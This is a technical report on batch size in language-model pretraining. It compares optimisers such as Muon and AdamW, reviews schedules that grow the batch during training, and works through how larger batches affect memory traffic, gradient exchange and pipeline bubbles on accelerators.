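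The 2019 experiments on real networks agreed with the model. Adam and K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates curvature more fully, had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum. Unlike momentum, they could also help at small batch sizes. Averaging the parameters over recent steps lowered the noise floor without slowing the descent, so a smaller batch could match the speed of a larger one.

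Dang and colleagues used the same kind of model to explain why scaling rules fail to transfer. For a simplified relative of Adam, the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size in directions where noise is large compared with curvature, and almost linearly in directions where noise is comparatively small. A network has both kinds of direction, so a single learning rate cannot be scaled correctly for both.

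### Muon against AdamW

Muon works on whole weight matrices. It takes the running average of a matrix's gradient and replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which gives every direction of the update about the same strength. The company Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, compared it with AdamW through the ratio

R(B) = tokens AdamW needs / tokens Muon needs

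for the same loss at the same batch size. For a 1-billion-parameter model on web text, the ratio was above 1 at every batch size. It generally increased with batch size for higher target losses, which a model reaches earlier in training, and at least held steady for lower ones. In separate runs with 500-million-parameter models and batches from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, Muon reached the target loss sooner on the same number of chips. Muon does more arithmetic per step than AdamW, but the overhead per token shrinks as the batch grows.

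If both optimisers follow the trade-off curve, R is the ratio of their Dmin values at very small batch sizes and the ratio of their Smin values at very large ones. Dividing the large-batch ratio by the small-batch ratio gives Muon's critical batch size relative to AdamW's. If AdamW needs 20% more tokens at every batch size, for example, Muon is more efficient but the two critical batch sizes are equal. Essential AI's results therefore support a higher critical batch size for Muon mainly at the higher target losses.

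Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, also report a ratio that grows with batch size, in models of up to about 200 million parameters. They state that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it needs about half the computation, since that would mean roughly half the tokens.

Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, found signs of the opposite trend. They trained a 320-million-parameter language model on C4 with batches of up to several million tokens. Muon generally needed less data than AdamW at small and moderate batch sizes, but the gap narrowed at the largest ones. On the trade-off curve, a shrinking ratio of AdamW's data requirement to Muon's would give Muon the lower critical batch size. The narrowing may be due to how the learning rate was tuned. In their image experiments,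 Sato and colleagues chose the learning rate at one batch size and scaled it by the square-root rule, which Dang and colleagues found to be a poor choice for Muon on text. If the language runs used the same rule, the largest batches would have suffered most.

Sato and colleagues also show that a training setup with a higher critical batch size can need more data. They define the critical batch size as the one that needs the least data to reach a target, which this report calls the optimal batch size. Their theory predicts that it falls as momentum rises. On C4 it was 32 sequences with a momentum coefficient of 0.95 and 128 with 0.80. It was higher in the lower-momentum run only because the updates were noisier, and even at its own best batch size that run needed three times as much data to reach the same gradient size.

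Two studies from 2026 add evidence but don't settle the disagreement. Dang and colleagues retuned five optimisers at every batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, always training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP, which applies Adam after rotating each matrix's gradients into a more convenient coordinate system, had the lowest loss up to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it ranked third, with a loss 0.021 higher than that of Shampoo, an older, related optimiser. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but 0.0037 higher at 2 million. This is the most careful comparison so far, and it shows that a ranking at one batch size may not hold at another. However, its largest batch size is well below those at which Essential AI and Sato and colleagues disagree.

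*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, from NVIDIA, covers far larger batches. One mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) was trained on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and a batch of 75 million tokens, it scored 74.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and averaged 61.9% on coding tests. With AdamW and a batch of 25 million, it scored 73.4% on MMLU and averaged 62.2% on coding. Muon roughly matched AdamW in about a third as many steps. A 72-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss with Muon and a batch of 50 million tokens than with AdamW and a batch of 25 million.

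These comparisons favour Muon, but they don't isolate the optimiser's effect. The larger-batch runs began with a small batch and increased it, while the 25-million-token baselines did not. The team also kept the weight decay at 0.1 and scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule, so τ grew with the batch size. NVIDIA reports that AdamW degrades at very large batch sizes, but because the weight decay wasn't retuned, it is unclear how much of the degradation is due to AdamW itself.

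### How poor tuning distorts the critical batch size

Researchers commonly tune a model at one moderate batch size and use a scaling rule to choose the settings for larger ones. Any error in the rule grows as the batch size gets further from the tuned one, and the badly tuned large-batch runs need extra tokens. An experimenter who attributes those tokens to batch size alone will underestimate the critical batch size.

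LAMB's developers reported that it outperformed Adam when training BERT at batch sizes of 16,384 sequences and above, which suggested that Adam could not use such large batches. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) describes new Adam baselines that scored higher than LAMB on a question-answering test after the same number of steps, both at 32,768 sequences and with a schedule that combined 65,536 and 32,768. The paper also identifies a fault in the official BERT code that made the learning rate jump at the end of warmup, and reports more than 3,000 copies of that code on GitHub.

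The way an optimiser is implemented can have the same effect. The standard version of SOAP updates its coordinate system only every ten steps or so, and each update leaves out the latest gradient. NVIDIA's team found that this made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge at large batch sizes. Updating the coordinates at every step and including the latest gradient removed the instability. A measurement with the standard version would have put the limit on batch size far too low.

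Poor tuning of the small-batch runs has the opposite effect. If their learning rate is too high, they waste tokens and large batches look better than they are, which may have happened in the runs by Zhou and colleagues. A fair comparison requires a separate search over learning rate, weight decay and momentum together at each batch size. This takes so much compute that few groups have done it for models above a billion parameters.

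## Schedules that increase the batch size during training

The critical batch size grows during training, so a fixed batch size that suits the run on average wastes tokens at the start and takes more steps than necessary at the end. Batch size warmup, also called a batch ramp, starts with a small batch and enlarges it during training. The developers of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and many other large models used a ramp, usually with stages chosen by hand. Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules for choosing the stages. In tests on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, two of these rules roughly matched the loss of a fixed batch with 36% and 43% fewer steps. Taking fewer steps saves time only if the developer adds chips as the batch grows. The groups disagree about when the batch should grow and what should happen to the learning rate when it does.

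### Replacing learning-rate decay

In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017), Smith, Kindermans and colleagues proposed training image classifiers with a constant learning rate and, wherever the schedule would lower it, raising the batch size by the same factor instead. They argued from the linear scaling rule that one step with learning rate η on a batch of 2B moves the parameters about as far, and adds as much noise, as two steps with learning rate η/2 on batches of B. The larger batch therefore processes the same data in half as many steps.

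Adam needs a different rule for trading learning rate against batch size. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) derives it from normalised gradient descent, a simplified relative of Adam that divides each gradient by its typical length. When noise dominates the gradient, that length is proportional to 1/√B for batch size B, so an update with learning rate η behaves like plain gradient descent with an effective learning rate proportional to η√B. Plain gradient descent gives equivalent results when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is the same, so the ratio to match here is η√B/B, or η/√B.

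Halving the learning rate η halves η/√B, where B is the batch size. Quadrupling the batch size at a constant learning rate also halves this ratio and saves the most steps, but it doubles the effective learning rate η√B, and training becomes unstable after enough such changes. Seesaw divides the learning rate by √2 and doubles the batch size, which halves η/√B and leaves η√B unchanged. According to the theory, training eventually becomes unstable if the batch size grows any faster than this.

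In practice, the algorithm starts from an ordinary cosine schedule and notes the token counts at which the learning rate has fallen by another factor of, say, 1.1. At each of these points, Seesaw divides the learning rate by √1.1 and multiplies the batch by 1.1. The batch size is therefore always inversely proportional to the learning rate of the original schedule. If that schedule has a peak η₀ and would take T steps, Seesaw takes

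steps = T × average of (original learning rate / η₀)

The derivation uses a quarter of a cosine wave, η₀ cos(πt/2T), whose average is 2/π of its peak. The number of steps therefore falls by 1 − 2/π, or 36.3%.

Meterez and colleagues call this the maximum theoretical speed-up, but it applies only to that curve. The more common half-wave that falls to a tenth of the peak averages 0.55 of the peak, so the same argument gives a 45% reduction. A warmup-stable-decay schedule that falls linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps averages 0.95, so Seesaw would save only 5%.

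The proof covers linear regression with noisy data and shows only that the avoidable errors of the two schedules are within a constant factor of each other, so experiments are needed to check whether the losses match. Meterez and colleagues trained models of 150, 300 and 600 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. For each starting batch size, they chose the learning rate that worked best with cosine decay and reused it for Seesaw, which, if anything, favours cosine decay. They took the critical batch sizes from measurements by Zhang and colleagues.

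| Model | Starting batch (tokens) | Relative to critical size | Loss, cosine | Loss, Seesaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26 million | equal | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
| 300 million | 0.52 million | equal | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 600 million | 1.05 million | equal | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |
| 300 million | 1.05 million | 2 times | 2.9369 | 2.9490 |
| 150 million | 1.05 million | 4 times | 3.1214 | 3.1318 |

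At the critical batch size, the losses differ by less than 0.001, and Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps. A fixed batch 57% larger would also save 36% of the steps, but interpolation between the cosine runs gives a loss of about 3.058 for the 150-million-parameter model and about 2.914 for the 300-million-parameter model, clearly worse than Seesaw's 3.035 and 2.870. The main runs used no weight decay, but the losses also matched closely when the group tuned weight decay for the smallest model.

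Towards the end of a run, Seesaw's batches are several times the critical batch size measured for the run as a whole. This need not waste many tokens, because McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises when the ratio of learning rate to batch size falls, and Seesaw lowers that ratio throughout the run.

The method fails when the starting batch is already too large. The last two rows of the table show losses about 0.01 higher than with cosine decay, and the gap widened as the group raised the starting batch to 8.4 million tokens. At these batch sizes, noise no longer dominates the gradient, so the derivation doesn't apply. Keeping the learning rate constant while the batch grew, as the theory for plain gradient descent suggests, did even worse.

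A one-dimensional example shows why a larger batch can't always replace a lower learning rate. If the gradient is noiseless and the optimiser divides it by its own length, every step has the same size at a fixed learning rate. The parameter ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, at a distance set by the learning rate. A larger batch can't help because there is no noise to remove, and only a lower learning rate brings the parameter closer.

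### Following the critical batch size

Merrill and colleagues keep the learning-rate schedule and increase the batch size because the model can use a larger batch. When they find through branched training that the critical batch size has reached twice the current batch size, they double the batch size and multiply the learning rate by √2, following the square-root rule.

They tested this on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with 608 billion tokens of pretraining, starting at 4.2 million tokens per batch. They read the thresholds from their measurements by eye and doubled the batch at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion. During the 50 billion tokens of mid-training that followed, the learning rate fell linearly to zero and the batch stayed at its final size. Two control runs kept the batch fixed at 4.2 million and 16.8 million tokens.

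| | Growing batch | Small fixed batch | Large fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including mid-training | 89,000 | 157,000 | 39,000 |
| Loss after pretraining | 2.5891 | 2.6057 | 2.5962 |
| Loss after mid-training | 2.5433 | 2.5486 | 2.5506 |
| Loss on C4 after mid-training | 2.7597 | 2.7622 | 2.7658 |
| Loss on the Pile after mid-training | 2.1521 | 2.1471 | 2.1586 |
| Bits per byte on test answers after mid-training | 1.0076 | 0.9999 | 1.0193 |

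The growing batch took 43% fewer steps than the small fixed batch, or about 40% fewer in pretraining alone. It also had the lowest training loss, but after mid-training its loss was only 0.0053 below the small batch's and 0.0073 below the large batch's. Both differences are smaller than the group's tolerance of 0.01, and each schedule had only one run.

Other measures favour the small batch. The last row shows how well each model predicts the correct answers to question-answering tests, with lower values being better. The small batch did best on this measure both before and after mid-training. It also finished with the lowest loss on the Pile, a public text collection held out for testing. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the growing batch does about as well with fewer steps, but doesn't show that it produces a better model.

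Before mid-training, the small-batch run had the highest loss of the three. The group followed the learning-rate schedule of a 4-trillion-token run, so the rate had barely fallen after 608 billion tokens and gradient noise was still keeping the small-batch run's loss high. Mid-training then lowered that run's loss by 0.057, compared with 0.046 for each of the others. Comparing batch sizes at a high learning rate can therefore give a different ranking from comparing them after the rate has decayed.

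The large fixed batch deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it used less than half as many steps as the growing batch and its final training loss was only 0.0073 higher. A developer with enough chips might accept that difference, though the large fixed batch also had the worst results on test answers.

Lau, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, adjust the batch automatically, using gradient noise. At each step, a "norm test" checks whether

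variance of single-example gradients / B ≤ r² × |g|²

where |g|² is the squared length of the batch gradient and r is a tolerance the developer chooses. If the test fails, the next batch grows to the size at which it should pass. Because noise lengthens the batch gradient too, the test passes on average when B is at least (1/r² − 1) times the simple noise scale. A tolerance of 0.2, for example, keeps the batch at 24 times the noise scale or more.

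The group reports that this did better than fixed batches and hand-designed ramps for Llama 2-family models with up to 3 billion parameters. Its version for data parallelism replaces single-example gradients with the average gradients that the replicas already compute. These averages vary less than single-example gradients, and the published formula doesn't correct for this, so the test becomes easier to pass as each replica processes more data. The choice of r therefore matters a great deal, and a value that works on one cluster may not suit another.

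Zhou and colleagues base their schedule on the optimal batch size for a constant learning rate. They first fit a curve f(D), the best fixed batch for a run of D tokens. At regular intervals, their algorithm raises the batch by the amount f has increased since the last change, multiplied by an adjustable factor:

new batch = old batch + (1 + m) × (f now − f at the last change)

In tests on mixture-of-experts and dense models with the Qwen3 architecture, the batch size rose from 2 million tokens to 4, 5 and then 6 million, increasing every 125 billion tokens. Training loss stayed lower than with a fixed batch of 4 million tokens, and scores on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU, were higher. The advantage also appeared with a cosine learning-rate schedule.

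This ramp takes about 140,000 steps to cover 500 billion tokens, compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch, because the first stage uses such small batches. However, it produced a better model from the same data. This advantage nearly vanished by the end of the run when the group reduced weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01. They raised the batch size by processing more sequences at once. When they instead lengthened the sequences from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, performance dropped at the last increase and took time to recover.

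The rule has a logical gap, which the group partly acknowledges by saying it has no proof. The curve f(D) gives the best batch size for the whole stretch from the start of a run to D tokens, and that size may be too small by the time the run reaches D tokens.

### Saving the large batch for the end

Other research justifies increasing the batch size without assuming that the noise scale rises. Noise from early steps has time to fade before training ends, but noise from the last steps adds directly to the final loss. A developer with a fixed number of tokens should therefore use larger batches near the end.

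Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, worked this out for linear regression with a constant learning rate. Let t be the training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Up to constant factors, the avoidable loss is

t^(−s) + ησ² ∫ K(t − u) / B(u) du

K(x) = (x + 1)^(−(2 − 1/a))

The first term is what remains to be learned, and only more steps reduce it. The second term sums the noise from every earlier time u, with each contribution divided by the batch size used at that time. The function K describes how fast the effect of that noise fades. The exponent a describes how quickly the inputs' variance falls off, as in the regression theory of Zhang and colleagues. When s is small, the task is hard and learning is slow.

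The best schedule depends on how hard the task is:

- If s is above 1 − 1/a, the task is easy and the batch should grow throughout the run.
- If s is below 1 − 1/a, the task is hard. The batch should stay at the smallest practical size for most of the run, to fit in as many steps as possible, and grow only near the end.

For hard tasks, the share of data to process after the switch to the larger batch size shrinks very slowly towards zero as the token budget grows. With s = 0.4 and a = 2, the values used in one of the group's simulations, a thousand times more data reduces the share by only about 37%.

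Late switching works because of what the group calls fast catch-up. When a small-batch run switches to a large batch, its loss quickly falls to that of a run that used the large batch from the start. Both runs have taken the same number of steps, so they have learned about the same amount and differ only in the noise from recent steps. That difference fades in proportion to x^(−(1 − 1/a)), where x is the training time since the switch.

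The group observed this in models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. For a 200-million-parameter model trained on 4 billion tokens, doubling the batch size worked best after about 70% of the data had been processed. The largest test used a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 billion parameters, 291 million of them active, trained on 1 trillion tokens. In that test, doubling the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens at 600 billion tokens gave a lower final loss than doubling it at 300 billion.

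Doubling the batch size late in training mainly saves tokens and shortens the run only a little. A run that switches after 70% of its data uses 41% fewer tokens than one that takes the same number of steps with the doubled batch throughout. It takes only 15% fewer steps than a run that uses the small batch throughout on the same amount of data.

Most of these tests also kept the learning rate constant to the end, so the late increase in batch size reduced noise in place of the usual learning-rate decay. In smaller tests with a cosine schedule, the loss still caught up, though more slowly near the end. For a model with 50 million parameters trained on 1 billion tokens, a constant learning rate with a late eightfold increase in batch size did about as well as cosine or warmup-stable-decay with a fixed batch size. It is not yet known whether a late increase still helps much in a large model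 whose learning rate decays to zero.

The regression theory also doesn't fit well with the measured scaling laws. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the hard tasks are exactly those for which the critical batch size does not grow with data. Their square-root law would make language modelling an easy task, for which the best two-stage schedule uses the large batch from the start. But language modelling behaved like a hard task in the training runs by Wang and colleagues. Both theories describe plain gradient descent on a linear model, so their division into easy and hard tasks probably doesn't carry over exactly to networks trained with Adam.

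### A schedule set by the learning-rate curve

Learning-rate decay already suppresses late noise, so the best batch schedule should depend on the shape of that decay. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived a formula for it. (This is not the Li group whose 2025 results Schaipp reanalysed.) They start from a bound on the loss for convex problems, those with a single bowl-shaped minimum. In this bound, noise from step t contributes

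ηₜ² / (Bₜ × Rₜ)

where Rₜ is the sum of the learning rates still to come. Minimising the total for a fixed number of steps and tokens gives

Bₜ ∝ ηₜ / √Rₜ

The peak learning rate and the model size cancel out, so the result depends only on the shape of the curve. The table shows the formula's batch sizes relative to the average.

| Learning-rate schedule | Start of the run | Later |
|---|---|---|
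| Constant | 0.5 times | Passes the average at 75% of steps, then rises without limit |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last 10% decaying to zero | 0.53 times | Reaches 2.3 times at 90% of steps, then stays constant |
| Linear decay to zero | 1 times | Constant throughout |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1 times | Peaks at 1.2 times after about 37% of steps, then falls to zero |

With linear decay, the falling learning rate already reduces the effect of gradient noise, so the batch size does not need to change. Cosine decay flattens out near zero, so the last steps barely change the parameters, and using large batches for them would waste data.

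For a 1-billion-parameter model, increasing the batch size during training lowered the best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 0.8% with cosine decay, 2.5% with warmup-stable-decay and 14.6% with a constant learning rate. In the main experiments, which used warmup-stable-decay and an optimiser related to Muon, Li and colleagues report compute-efficiency gains of 15% for dense models and 6% for mixture-of-experts models. They reused the learning rate and weight decay tuned for the fixed batch size, so the comparison doesn't favour their method.

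The experiments included a dense model with 6.6 billion parameters, but its results are weak evidence about large training runs. Its stated budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs covers only about 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. The 15% figure comes from models trained on 50 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the largest reported budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, is enough for a model with only about 1.8 billion parameters.

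Batch size and numerical precision also limit the gain. In theory the gain shrinks in proportion to the batch size, although the group still saw a useful improvement at eight times their base batch of 128,000 tokens. It disappeared when they did all the arithmetic in 16-bit precision, whereas most training runs keep some of it in 32-bit.

### Early or late growth

Merrill and colleagues start enlarging the batch as soon as the critical batch size permits, while Wang and colleagues wait until most of the data has been used. The two rules don't conflict sharply in the existing experiments. In the 608-billion-token OLMo run, the two doublings came 28% and 83% of the way through, so the second was late by either standard.

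The two rules diverge in longer runs, because the first depends on how many tokens have been processed and the second on how many are left. In the original OLMo run of 4 trillion tokens, the thresholds of 168 and 503 billion come after 4% and 13% of the data. A schedule with these thresholds would take 70% fewer steps than the small fixed batch. Waiting until 70% of the data and then quadrupling the batch would reduce the number of steps by only about 23%.

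The disagreement is partly about the goal. In the late-switching theory, the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data, regardless of training time. Merrill and colleagues aim for the fewest steps that leave the loss roughly unchanged. A developer who cares about both loss and training time should probably switch somewhere in between. Choosing that point well requires knowing how much switching earlier raises the loss, which neither group measured in runs of several trillion tokens.

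Under cosine decay, the formula from Li and colleagues shrinks the batch towards the end of training, whereas Seesaw makes it largest there. Their aims also differ, since the formula holds the number of steps fixed and Seesaw is designed to reduce it. The formula assumes a constant noise scale. A rising noise scale would favour larger batches late in the run, so the optimal batch size under cosine decay may fall less steeply than the formula predicts, or not fall at all. The predicted benefit of the formula's schedule is small, with the noise term falling by 6% under cosine decay and 23% under warmup-stable-decay.

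### The learning rate when the batch grows

Meterez and colleagues argue that the rule used in the OLMo experiment will eventually make training diverge. The table shows what happens under three rules each time the batch doubles, assuming that noise dominates the gradient.

| Rule | Learning rate η | Effective learning rate η√B | Noise level η/√B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | Divided by √2 | Unchanged | Halved |
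| Zhou and colleagues | Unchanged | Multiplied by √2 | Divided by √2 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Multiplied by √2 | Doubled | Unchanged |

Under the last rule, the effective learning rate doubles each time the batch size doubles, so training must become unstable after enough doublings. The OLMo run doubled its batch size only twice, which raised the effective rate about fourfold, and it stayed stable. If the critical batch size levels off at 17 million tokens, there will be no further doublings. The assumption about noise also fails as batches grow. Once the true gradient dominates, each doubling raises the effective rate by a factor of only √2, which an ordinary decay schedule can offset.

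The warning has some experimental support. In Seesaw's tests on a 150-million-parameter model, Meterez and colleagues also tried keeping the learning rate constant and quadrupling the batch size at each change. This doubles the effective learning rate each time, as the OLMo rule does, and the run ended with a higher loss than the baseline.

Even where training stays stable, raising the learning rate doesn't seem to help. Zhou and colleagues found that square-root scaling was no better than an unchanged learning rate as their batch grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens. They attribute this to the higher rate adding back the noise that the larger batch removes. Dang and colleagues' mid-run switch with Muon also went badly under the square-root rule. Leaving the learning rate on its original schedule therefore looks like the safer default for a modest ramp, though nobody has compared the three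 rules in a single large run.

### Decay against growth at matched ratios

Li and colleagues also tested the premise behind the 2017 proposal, that only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with AdamW for 10,000 steps on 2.6 billion tokens. In each pair of runs, they lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak at a fixed batch size in one run and raised the batch size tenfold at a fixed learning rate in the other, so the ratio was the same in both runs at every step.

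Learning-rate decay gave the lower final loss in all nine pairs, which covered three schedules and three peak learning rates. The gap was 0.017 to 0.051 at the two higher peaks and 0.136 to 0.743 at the lowest.

These results show that η/B alone doesn't determine how training goes, but they are not a fair test of the swap that Smith and colleagues proposed. Their method keeps the learning rate at its peak and lets the number of steps fall. Here both runs had to use the same number of steps and tokens, so the batch-growth run had to start with a smaller batch and a lower learning rate. For the cosine schedule, its constant rate works out at 32% of the peak, while the decaying run averaged 55%. The batch-growth run could therefore move its parameters only about 57% as far. This would hurt most when the peak was already too low, and the largest gaps did occur at the lowest peak.

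The test also matched η/B, the ratio for plain gradient descent, although the optimiser was AdamW. If η/√B sets the noise level for Adam, a tenfold larger batch lowers the noise only 3.2-fold, while the decaying learning rate lowers it tenfold. Seesaw corrected both problems in its experiments by using Adam's ratio and letting the number of steps fall. Growing the batch this way worked as well as decaying the learning rate at batch sizes up to the critical batch size, but worse above it.

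## How a larger batch raises accelerator utilisation

Besides reducing the number of steps, a larger batch can keep each accelerator busier. Chips then spend less time waiting for data from memory, gradients from other chips, or earlier stages of a model split by layers. Once a chip rarely has to wait, increasing the batch further does not raise its utilisation, although it may still let engineers add more chips.

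### Waiting for memory

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. To multiply an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix, a chip performs IJK multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. It must also read both matrices from memory and write the result. If each number takes one byte (8-bit precision), the chip moves at least IK + KJ + IJ bytes. The arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved:

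intensity = IJK / (IK + KJ + IJ) = 1 / (1/I + 1/J + 1/K)

At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second, but its memory can deliver only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it therefore needs about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte to stay fully occupied. When two square matrices are multiplied, this ratio is a third of their side length, so the sides must be at least 896 long. With sides half that length, the chip can reach only half its peak rate. The minimum side length is almost the same at 16-bit precision, because the chip does half as many operations per second and each number takes twice as many bytes.

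When a language model layer multiplies matrices, two of the three dimensions come from the weight matrix, and the third is the number of tokens the chip processes at once. Suppose the weight matrix is 8,192 by 32,768. With 100 tokens, the intensity is 98, a third of what the chip needs. About 310 tokens are enough. The backward pass multiplies matrices with the same three dimensions, so it also needs about 310 tokens.

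A training sequence of 4,096 tokens is far above this threshold, so memory traffic should not limit a wide, dense model even with one sequence per chip. But the formula is optimistic, because it counts each number as moving only once and leaves out attention and many smaller operations that do little arithmetic per byte.

Splitting the model also raises the threshold. If engineers divide the longer side of the weight matrix among 64 chips, each chip multiplies by an 8,192-by-512 piece and needs almost 800 tokens to reach it. In a mixture-of-experts model with 8 of 256 experts active, a chip holding all the experts would need about 10,000 tokens to give each expert 310.

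Gradient accumulation doesn't help with memory traffic, because the chip has to read the weights again for every microbatch.

### Exchanging gradients

When data-parallel replicas average their gradients, each receives about two numbers per parameter, regardless of how many replicas there are or how many tokens they have processed. But the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of tokens.

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online book, derives the point at which the exchange begins to slow training. Let N be the number of parameters, b the number of tokens each chip processes per step, F the chip's peak FLOP/s and W its network bandwidth in bytes per second. With two bytes per number,

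backward-pass arithmetic time = 4Nb / F

exchange time = 4N / W

The software can send one layer's gradients while the chip computes the next layer's, which hides the exchange completely if the arithmetic takes longer. The condition is

b > F / W

The number of parameters cancels, so the threshold is the same for small and large models. For Google's TPU v5p it is 2,550 tokens per chip when the replicas communicate along one axis of the chips' three-dimensional network, and 850 when they use all three. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) gives a threshold of about 2,500 tokens for an H100 exchanging gradients with other servers. A faster chip can need a larger batch to reach the same utilisation if the network is no faster. *GPUs for LLMs* gives 5,625 tokens for the newer B200, which does arithmetic 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but has no faster a network between servers.

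The table applies these formulas to a 7-billion-parameter model on H100s, assuming a network bandwidth of 400 billion bytes per second and that every chip runs at its peak rate. The arithmetic column includes the forward pass.

| Tokens per GPU | Arithmetic | Exchange | Idle share without overlap | Idle share with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 43 ms | 70 ms | 62% | 49% |
| 2,048 | 87 ms | 70 ms | 45% | 12% |
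| 4,096 | 174 ms | 70 ms | 29% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 695 ms | 70 ms | 9% | 0% |

In practice, chips run well below their peak rate, so computation takes longer and more of the gradient exchange can overlap with it. But networks also run below their rated speed, which makes the exchange take longer.

Mixture-of-experts models have a much higher threshold because the replicas exchange gradients for every expert, while each token uses only a few. With 4 of 128 experts active, the threshold rises 32-fold, to about 80,000 tokens per GPU. Engineers usually avoid this by placing different experts on different chips, so each chip has fewer gradients to exchange.

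Accumulation reduces this kind of waiting, but the benefit is smaller with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which saves memory by dividing the weights among the replicas and gathering them when a layer needs them. FSDP normally gathers the weights again on every pass, so accumulation doesn't reduce that traffic per training example.

A larger batch also does not reduce communication relative to arithmetic in other ways of splitting a model. Tensor parallelism divides individual weight matrices among chips, and pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers. Both send intermediate results for every token, so the traffic grows as fast as the arithmetic.

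### Pipeline bubbles

In a pipeline, the chips holding the later layers can't start until those holding the earlier layers have finished. If the whole batch moved through 16 stages as one block, only one stage would be working at any moment, and each stage's chips would be idle 94% of the time. Engineers therefore divide each replica's share of the batch into microbatches, which follow one another through the stages.

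The last of p stages waits for p − 1 time slots before the first microbatch arrives, then works for m slots, one per microbatch. The backward pass mirrors this, and every stage has the same amount of work, so

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

Interleaving shrinks the bubble without a larger batch. Each chip holds several separate groups of layers, and every microbatch passes through it several times. With i groups per chip, the idle share becomes

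idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + im)

The table compares the two schedules for 16 stages.

| Microbatches | Simple schedule | Interleaved, four groups per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48% | 19% |
| 32 | 32% | 10% |
| 64 | 19% | 6% |
| 128 | 10% | 3% |

Interleaving with four groups has the same effect as using four times as many microbatches. It also sends about four times as much data between stages, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider worthwhile because the amount is small.

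Another schedule, published by Qi and colleagues in 2024, removes the bubble entirely. The backward pass computes the gradients of the intermediate results, which the previous stage is waiting for, and the gradients of the weights, which aren't needed until the parameter update. The schedule computes the weight gradients later, in time that would otherwise be idle. It needs about twice as much memory as interleaving and at least 2p − 1 microbatches, or 31 for 16 stages. Better schedules thus lower the number of microbatches a pipeline needs, but its utilisation still depends on the batch size.

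Engineers could also split the same batch into more, smaller microbatches. That shrinks the pipeline bubble but lowers arithmetic intensity, because each microbatch requires another read of the weights. A larger batch provides more microbatches of the same size, which shrinks the bubble without lowering arithmetic intensity.

Suppose 1,024 GPUs hold 64 replicas of a model, each split into 16 stages, with one 4,096-token sequence per microbatch. A batch of 4.2 million tokens gives each replica 16 microbatches, and a batch of 16.8 million gives it 64. Under the simple schedule, the larger batch takes 2.5 times as long per step and processes four times as many tokens, so throughput rises by 57% on the same chips. If the critical batch size were 4 million tokens, however, training with the larger batch would need about 2.5 times as many tokens and take roughly 60% longer.

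### Added chips and fixed chips

Whether a larger batch raises utilisation depends partly on whether the engineers also add chips, and on how they divide the batch among them.

| Cause of waiting | What has to be large | Does accumulation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic | Tokens per microbatch | No |
| Gradient exchange | Tokens per replica per step | Yes |
| Pipeline bubble | Microbatches per replica per step | Yes |

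When the number of chips grows with the batch, each chip has as much work as before, so utilisation stays roughly level. How To Scale Your Model uses the example of training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens with a batch of 16 million tokens. At 850 tokens per chip, data parallelism could spread that batch over about 18,800 TPU v5p chips, and the run would take 17 days at 50% utilisation. Doubling both the batch and the number of chips would halve the time, provided the run needed no extra tokens. Doubling only the chips would leave each with 425 tokens, too few to keep it busy during the gradient exchange.

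Experiments that add chips as the batch grows are weak evidence of whether batch size improves utilisation. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, the number of TPU v5p chips rose from 8 to 128 as the batch grew from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. From 1 million tokens upwards, each chip processed at least 65,000 tokens per step, many times the number needed to hide communication between chips behind computation. The shorter training times at large batch sizes must therefore have come mainly from the additional chips. Facebook likewise kept 32 images per GPU when it went from 8 GPUs to 256 for its one-hour ResNet-50 run.

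With a fixed number of chips, a larger batch can raise utilisation only by reducing the time they spend waiting. Engineers can enlarge the microbatch until it fills the memory or saturates the chip, and after that they have to accumulate gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter example, a GPU processing 16,384 tokens per step spends 9% of its time exchanging gradients if none of the exchange overlaps with computation. Accumulating over more passes could therefore raise throughput by at most 10%, and it would not raise throughput at all if the exchange already overlapped fully with computation.

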